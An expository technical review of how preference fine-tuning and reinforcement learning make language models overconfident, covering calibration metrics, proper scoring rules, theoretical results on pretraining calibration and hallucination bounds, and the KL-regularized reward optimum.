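# How preference fine-tuning degrades the calibration of language models

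## Calibration, the training stages and the measures

A language model trained only to predict text is often fairly well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. After further training as an assistant or a reasoning model, it is usually overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than the share of answers it gets right. Its accuracy may rise during this training, but its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether a given answer is correct.

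Recent papers take this decline as their starting point. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) attributes it to training on human preferences, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes it to both that training and the fine-tuning on example responses that usually precedes it. The evidence that base models are well calibrated is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found good calibration in models of up to 52 billion parameters. On mathematical reasoning, however, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that every base model tested was overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy above 0.3, and that reinforcement learning on correct answers made the overconfidence worse.

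### The training stages

Pretraining produces the base model. The model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. All training after this stage is called post-training.

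Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen example responses, usually to instructions. The model learns to answer a request, whereas a base model might simply continue the text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people choosing the better of two responses. Developers fit a reward model to those choices. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the reward model as taking in a prompt and a response and outputting a single number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. OpenAI used this sequence for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the outputs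 of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but it trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. Its loss builds on the Bradley–Terry model (*InstructionCP*, 2024), which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

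Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a check of the final answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard reward as 1 if the output matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Many RLVR runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards.

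Developers usually chain these stages. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe, applies SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. The developers of Trillion 7B, a multilingual model, followed this recipe, using about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 10,000 prompts, mostly mathematics, for RLVR with GRPO (*Trillion 7B Technical Report*, 2025). Leading commercial models go through many more rounds, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that their developers have not released the full details. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it therefore shows the combined effect of several stages.

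### What counts as a model's confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of groups of answers and does not identify which answers in a group are right. Other kinds of models can also be overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one and found that the deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

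Unlike an image classifier, which outputs a probability with each prediction, a language model outputs text, and researchers have several ways of getting a probability from it. The next three paragraphs use the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", from one of Kadavath and colleagues' prompts, as an example. The probabilities in them are invented.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. An evaluator lists options, say (A) James Monroe, (B) Thomas Jefferson and (C) George Washington, and reads off the probability that the next token is B, perhaps 0.8. Without the letters, the probability of the right answer is split among "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and longer phrasings, and Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration when a model had to write out the text of an option. For answers of several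 tokens, evaluators often normalize for length by taking the T-th root of the product of the T token probabilities, since a long answer would otherwise get a low confidence score just because of its length.

To measure P(True), the evaluator first has the model propose an answer, such as "Thomas Jefferson". A second prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and offers the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A, perhaps 0.7.

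Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in the output that expresses how confident the model is. A model asked for an answer and a percentage might write "Thomas Jefferson, 95%". In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that users, and programs acting on a model's output, normally see only the generated text, so they rely on the stated number or any hedging in the text.

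To measure sampling confidence, researchers ask a model the same question many times and calculate the share of samples that give the same answer. The prompt in Kadavath and colleagues lists five brainstormed answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, Jefferson, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Three of the five refer to Jefferson, which gives a sampling confidence of 0.6. Counting only identical strings would give 0.4, so researchers group the samples by meaning.

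### The measures, on 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Average confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 and accuracy is 64 out of 100, or 0.64, so the model is overconfident by 0.14.

A reliability diagram plots these results. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here both points, (0.9, 0.70) and (0.6, 0.55), fall below it, so the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

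Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. For the example this is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. It equals the overall overconfidence only because both bins err in the same direction.

The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence pᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

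Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each of the 42 right answers stated at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and each of the 18 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The sum over all 100 answers is 25, so the score is 0.25. A model that stated 0.5 every time would get the same score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking:

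AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one)

with ties counting half. There are 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 18 = 756 of them, and 1,152 are ties, so AUROC is (756 + 576) / 2,304, or about 0.58. This is only a little above the 0.5 of a coin toss. Because AUROC depends on order alone, adding the same amount to every confidence would leave it unchanged.

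The Brier score belongs to a family known as proper scoring rules. If S(q, a) is the penalty for stating confidence q when the outcome is a, the rule is proper when no statement has a lower expected penalty than the true probability p:

E[S(p, a)] ≤ E[S(q, a)] for every q

The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is proper. The logarithmic score, −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q), is also proper, and the pretraining loss is its counterpart for next-token prediction. Absolute error is not proper, because it can reward exaggeration. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

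### Why a low ECE can mean little

Suppose the model stated 0.64, its overall accuracy, on every question instead of using two confidence levels. All 100 answers would fall in one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so ECE would be zero. But every pair would be tied, so AUROC would be 0.5, and the stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. A better fix would replace 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.55, the accuracies of the two groups.

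| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as given | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 0.64 on every answer | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 or 0.55, by group | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the one that keeps the ranking has a lower Brier score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) explain why in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, where they split the expected value of a proper scoring rule into a calibration part and a discrimination part. In the example, the original Brier score of 0.250 consists of 0.025 for miscalibration and 0.225 that no relabelling of the two levels could remove.

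Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the trick on a real image classifier. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images and used that number as its confidence for every prediction. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's log-probabilities by one fitted constant, reduced ECE only to 2.59%. But the Brier score worsened from 22.73 to 27.51 on the same percentage scale, and the logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, more than doubled. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have ranked the useless method first, so they recommend reporting a proper scoring rule as well.

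A model can also state the same, overly high confidence for every answer. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, and asked it for verbalized confidence. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by stating 100% confidence for every answer.

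Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics should be used only to diagnose a system during development, not to judge it. This is persuasive for choosing between two systems, but less so for determining what training did to calibration, because post-training changes accuracy too. A model that is right half the time and always states 0.5 confidence has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. If training raises its accuracy to 90% and it now always states 1, its Brier score improves to 0.10 although it has become overconfident. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) similarly point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that developers already train against a proper scoring rule, yet the resulting models are often miscalibrated. Studies of post-training need to report calibration metrics, proper scores and accuracy.

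ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. If 34 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right, the model would have been underconfident there, and separate bins would give an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 would hold all 100 answers, with average confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.76, and ECE would drop to 0.02 because the two errors cancel. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but each holds fewer answers, so the estimates are noisier. Most of a modern network's confidences are near 1, so one or two bins determine the result. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reviews work reporting that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins of equal count, while Guo and colleagues use equal widths.

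ECE also depends on which answer options the evaluator scores. On a four-option question, evaluators usually score only the option with the highest probability. Suppose the model gives its top option a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally, while the top option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The gap is 0.20 for the top option and about 0.07 for each of the others, so the average over all four is 0.10, half the figure for the top option alone. Kadavath and colleagues also found a larger ECE when they scored only the top option. They drew their calibration charts from every option but computed ECE from the top one, so the charts and the ECE values measure different quantities.

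Differences between confidence channels can be even larger. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions. The probability of the answer sequence had an ECE of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.74, P(True) had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.63, and verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.83. An ECE therefore means little without knowing the channel, task and binning used, and comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies.

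### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied how post-training affects calibration in several ways, which support different claims. Mathematical arguments show which probabilities an objective rewards at its optimum, though real training runs do not reach that optimum. Measurements of released models, such as the before-and-after plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, show that calibration changed in systems people use, but rarely which stage changed it. Controlled experiments, in which researchers start from one model and alter only the reward or the training data, are the best evidence of cause. Most use models with a few billion parameters, and whether the results hold for the largest systems remains unknown. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can detect whether a model still contains information about correctness that its stated confidence no longer reflects,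 but they cannot show that the model uses it. Trials of remedies measure how much calibration developers can recover and how much accuracy they lose. A remedy that works does not by itself identify the cause, since temperature scaling, for example, reduces overconfident probabilities whatever produced them.

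## Why next-word training tends to produce calibrated models

The pretraining loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, so correcting a model's miscalibrated probabilities would lower its loss, even though cross-entropy does not score confidence directly.

Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, and the text contains that answer only 60% of the time. The model could lower the probability to 0.6 and divide the remaining 0.4 among the other answers in the same proportions as before. Its loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on the questions where the favoured answer was right and fall by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the others. The average change is

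0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the model does better by being less confident. The saving grows roughly with the square of the error. A model that gave 0.61 where it should have given 0.60 would save only about 0.0002, so training does much more to correct large errors in confidence than small ones.

### Why a proper loss is not enough

This calculation assumes that the model can change its probability on these questions without making its other predictions worse. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where it cannot. Half of the data points are labelled negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are labelled positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two kinds are equally common, so the right probability there is 0.5. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, which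 has to rise through this range to separate the points on either side, so its probabilities there are wrong almost everywhere. Logistic regression could also produce a flat line at 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that calibration depends on a more local condition. Let f(x) be the predicted probability, y the outcome and ℓ a strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimizes). The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when

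E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))] for every function κ

where κ is any rule for relabelling probabilities, such as "replace 0.7 with 0.6". If predictions of 0.7 come true 60% of the time, that rule lowers the loss. If they come true 70% of the time, no replacement for 0.7 can help, because the loss is proper. A predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible loss, like the model that stated its overall accuracy on every question. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which the saving available from gradual relabelling limits how large the calibration error can be.

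A deep network can represent a relabelling of this kind with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue, informally, that a network should be calibrated once training has made the easy reductions in loss. This may also explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident despite being trained with a proper loss. Developers had trained such networks to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so the loss on the training images was a poor guide to the loss on new images, which lower confidence would still have reduced. Developers train many language models on each text only once, which keeps the training loss close to the loss on new text.

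### Early measurements on multiple-choice questions

When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, so the argument applies directly. Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and on several other question sets. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. This fits the local condition above, which a model can meet without being accurate.

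The format of the question strongly affected calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help. When they showed the model one option and asked whether it was true or false, the same model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

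The model was worse at judging its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC, so they did more to correct the level of confidence than to separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

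### From tokens to meanings

Most questions are not multiple choice, and a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so calibrated token probabilities do not by themselves give calibrated answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens although they mostly produce gibberish.

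Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of how calibration could extend from tokens to meanings. They start with a function B that sorts outputs into classes. For the question about the third president of the United States, "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Jefferson" would belong to one class and "James Monroe" to another. The probability of a class k is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs z in it:

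π(k) = Σ p(z), over all z with B(z) = k

The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class. Sampling confidence estimates this probability. The model is calibrated with respect to B if the most likely class contains the reference answer for 70% of the questions where the model's confidence is 0.7.

Next, they consider small changes to the model. Each change multiplies the probability of every output in the top class by exp(τ(c)), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here c is the model's confidence on that question, and τ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. For example, lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 requires a multiplier of about 0.643, since 0.7 × 0.643 ≈ 0.45 and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

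Their Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if no change of this kind reduces its cross-entropy loss. They call the second property local loss optimality. The main step of the proof is to calculate how fast the loss changes as one begins to apply τ:

E[τ(c) × (c − r)]

where r is 1 if the reference answer is in the top class and 0 otherwise. If no τ reduces the loss, this expression must be zero for every τ, which is possible only if c equals the average of r at every confidence level. That is the definition of calibration. In the other direction, the loss is a convex function of the change, so if the slope is zero at the starting point, the loss is already at its minimum. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping outputs.

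Nakkiran and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that pretraining reaches such a point. Specifically, they assume that it has already made any change that would lower the loss and that the model could easily learn. They consider this a weak assumption because it does not require the model to be the best possible one. They also cite a related proof that the network with the lowest loss in a family of networks cannot be improved by any change that somewhat smaller networks could compute. But actual training may not find that network.

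It remains to explain which changes are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Jefferson" less likely as an answer it has to adjust its very first token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the required change multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (exp(τ) − 1) × g

before rescaling. Here g is the probability that the response will end up in the top class if the model writes that token next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 0.98 after "Thomas", 0.02 after "James" and 0.70 after "The". To lower the overall confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, the model must multiply the probability of starting with "Thomas" by 0.87 after rescaling and that of "James" by 1.32, while leaving "The" unchanged. This is simple arithmetic for a network that can compute g.

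A model therefore needs to be able to predict its own answer, but it doesn't need to predict the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues simplify this into a condition they can test without an answer key. A base model should be calibrated if, with a little extra training, it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

The condition should usually hold when a base model answers directly. It should often fail with chain of thought, because a model that has to work through a long calculation usually cannot predict the result beforehand. Preference training and RLVR do not use cross-entropy loss, so Theorem 7 gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it does not rule it out. SFT still uses cross-entropy, so the argument extends to it.

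### Tests on open-ended questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four question sets:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems.
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems.
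- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions.
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

Each prompt included five solved examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets, a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped matching answers, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They calculated sampling confidence from these groups and checked whether the most common answer was right. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

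Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the evaluations where they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not vary noticeably with model size, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. On competition mathematics, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had errors of about 0.03 or less with both phrase and sentence answers. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The two studies measure different things, and a small model may have trouble with lettered options even if it can predict its own answers to open questions.

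With chain of thought, the same base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics, erring toward underconfidence. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 0.6, while the accuracy of the most common answer may be close to 1. Part of this gap comes from scoring the most common answer rather than a single response. In that example, a response picked at random would be right about 60% of the time, which matches the confidence. This may also help explain why *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found base models overconfident on mathematical reasoning, since the most common of many answers is often more accurate than a single response.

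To test the condition itself, they took five Qwen2.5 base models and sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K training question. They then used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, to train the models to give final answers immediately, without reasoning. The target was the model's own distribution of answers, including the wrong ones. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how far the predicted distribution was from the real one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

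Models that could predict their answers well were also well calibrated. The large prediction errors and large calibration errors occurred together, in all the chain-of-thought cases and in the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the overall comparison, because prediction error measures the condition that is supposed to produce calibration. But the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one question set. Much of the pattern comes from the chain-of-thought cases, and chain of thought could also harm calibration for some other reason.

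Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. With chain of thought they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics set. To separate the effects of SFT and DPO, Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | None | Better calibrated |
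| Zephyr 7B, SFT version | SFT | Better calibrated |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO version | SFT, then DPO | Significantly miscalibrated |

The theory predicts this result, because the first two models were trained with a proper loss and DPO does not use one. But the result comes from a single lineage with one set of preference data, and another lineage might give a different result for SFT. SFT uses far less text than pretraining, so a model can overfit that text, as the older image classifiers did with their training data. A model that matches the example responses in SFT also need not be calibrated on trivia. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found higher calibration error in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but that comparison does not separate the effect of SFT from that of any preference training that followed it.

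### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

Calibration does not make a model truthful. Suppose a user asks a base model for the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. If the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, since each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But any date it states will almost certainly be wrong, and it will usually state one, because texts about birthdays give dates and rarely say that the date is unknown.

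Kalai and Vempala calculate how often a calibrated model must make up facts. They consider facts, such as birthdays, that cannot be predicted from the rest of the training data. An estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good approximates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others must be missing from it. A model that states birthdays as often as people do will therefore have to make up a similar share of them. Kalai and Vempala prove that, apart from small correction terms, the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration. The proof assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document and no prompts.

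Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". Their bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give the only answer to their question, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364, so with a billion examples and an s of 20%, the bound is about 0.19 − δ. A calibrated model, for which δ is near 0, would therefore state a wrong birthday at least about 19% of the time. The paper also describes an efficient way to build a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so the bound cannot be raised much.

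The δ in this formula is simpler than ECE. It measures the difference between how often the model produces the outputs to which it assigns more than a certain probability and how often those outputs occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of those outputs up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Theorem 7 uses the same reasoning for every confidence level instead of one threshold. A small δ is therefore a weaker requirement than a small ECE, and even a model that gives every output the same probability meets it.

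However, Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in its training data. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so models probably invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

It also does not apply to every language model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never make a false statement. Such a program would have a large δ, because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in the training text, but it would not be overconfident. The bound therefore gives developers a reason to move away from the distribution a base model learns, but it does not explain why post-trained models are overconfident. Kalai and colleagues attribute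 that to grading that gives a guess a chance of credit and gives an admission of ignorance none.

Calibration is useful even when a model makes false statements. If a researcher asked the calibrated model in the first example for the unknown birthday 50 times, few dates would appear more than twice, and the sampling confidence would be about 0.04. The model would still state a wrong date each time, but the disagreement among its answers would show that it was guessing.

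### Gaps in the theory and exceptions among base models

The most important unproved step in Nakkiran and colleagues' account is the assumption that pretraining finds every easy improvement. Their formal result about single tokens shows that a network could represent the required changes, but it doesn't show that training would learn them. The LoRA experiment gives some evidence that training tends to learn the changes a network can represent, but only for one family of models.

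The theory also concerns calibration on the training data, but a model tested on trivia has trained on a huge mixture of text that includes only a little trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the mixture is broad enough for the model to behave as though it had trained on each question set separately. They expect this assumption to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the answers people often write differ from the true ones. Kadavath and colleagues did find that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but the models chose from lettered options instead of producing their own answers. The finding therefore does not settle whether the models would be well calibrated on open questions.

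Another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues shows how much calibration can depend on the training data. They trained models with cross-entropy to predict, before answering a question, whether their answer would be correct. The largest models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, which resembled the training data. Calibration was very poor on a text-completion task, because the models predicted low probabilities for every passage. Adding that task to the training data fixed the problem.

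The theory also covers only the calibration of the probability of the most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibrating the whole distribution over answers would require a model to learn too many different changes. They do not test verbalized confidence. A base model could have well-calibrated probabilities and still write "95%" after an answer it gives in only half of its samples.

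Some base models are less well calibrated than their post-trained versions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models on identifying what a user wants from a short message. Post-training made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.173 in the base model to 0.066 in the instruction-tuned one, and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.220 to 0.085. The study only approximated the models' confidence in free text, so the exact values are uncertain. The prompts also contained no solved examples, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues always gave five. Without examples, a base model may continue the prompt with something other than an answer, so its probabilities may be only weakly related to which answer is right.

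## What reward maximization does to probabilities, and whether they should stay calibrated

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model gives each answer the probability with which it occurs in the text. RLHF and RLVR score the responses themselves, so probabilities matter only because they determine how often each response appears. For a given prompt, the standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

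J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and r(y) is its reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in where the reward comes from.

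### The probabilities that maximize the objective

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, solving for π(y) gives

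π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other distribution does as well, by rewriting the objective as

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the formula for π* with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

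For two responses, Z cancels and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Rewards affect the probabilities only through their differences divided by β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a published value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

### A reward for being right

Suppose a calibrated base model answers many questions, each with two possible answers. It always assigns the more likely answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer is right 70% of the time. The model cannot distinguish the questions where that answer is right from those where it is wrong. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for the more likely answer and 0.3 for the other.

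The starting odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the difference in reward is 0.4. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.8) = 2.23, which gives 5.19, or a probability of 0.84. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4) = 54.6 and the probability becomes 0.99. The favoured answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 0.14 at β = 0.5 and by 0.29 at β = 0.1.

The reward favours this because a model that samples its answers at 0.7 and 0.3 is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while one that always gives the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from going that far. At β = 0.5 the objective is 0.58 for the starting model, 0.61 at the optimum and 0.52 for a model that always gives the favoured answer, so the penalty for complete certainty exceeds the gain in reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic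 Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without a penalty, if 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other, a model maximizing a faithful reward would always give the first.

The same calculation for other starting probabilities, each equal to the accuracy of the favoured answer, gives:

| Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
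| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.9994 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99996 |

The rows stay in the same order, so an AUROC computed from exact probabilities would not change. But with β = 0.1, an evaluator who estimated confidence by drawing 50 samples per question would almost always see 50 identical answers in both of the last two rows and could not tell the two groups apart.

This reward should not make a model overconfident when it considers every answer equally likely. For the unknown birthday in the previous section, every date has the same chance of being right and therefore the same expected reward, so the distribution stays flat. This holds only if the reward is exact, and the scores of a learned reward model contain errors. If an error made the scores of two equally likely dates differ by 0.3, then at β = 0.1 the odds between them would become exp(3), or about 20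 to 1. The model would give one date about 95% of their combined probability without having learned anything about the birthday.

### A reward fitted to raters

In RLHF the reward usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the share of raters who prefer the first response to

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Suppose the starting model also gives that answer a probability of 0.7. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.847) = 0.7/0.3, which squares them from 2.33 to 5.44 and raises the probability from 0.7 to about 0.845. For other values of β, the optimum raises the odds to the power 1 + 1/β, so 0.7 becomes 0.93 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

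DPO has the same optimum when the preference data contain the true 70–30 split. If each pair has only one label, though, the data record a unanimous preference. The DPO loss for such a pair is

−log σ(β × increase in log-odds)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This loss keeps falling as the odds grow, so nothing in it tells the model to stop at the raters' real split.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the multiplication as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Under this interpretation, squaring the odds is reasonable if the raters supply independent evidence as strong as the model's own. But raters and the model often draw on the same public knowledge, which the update then counts twice.

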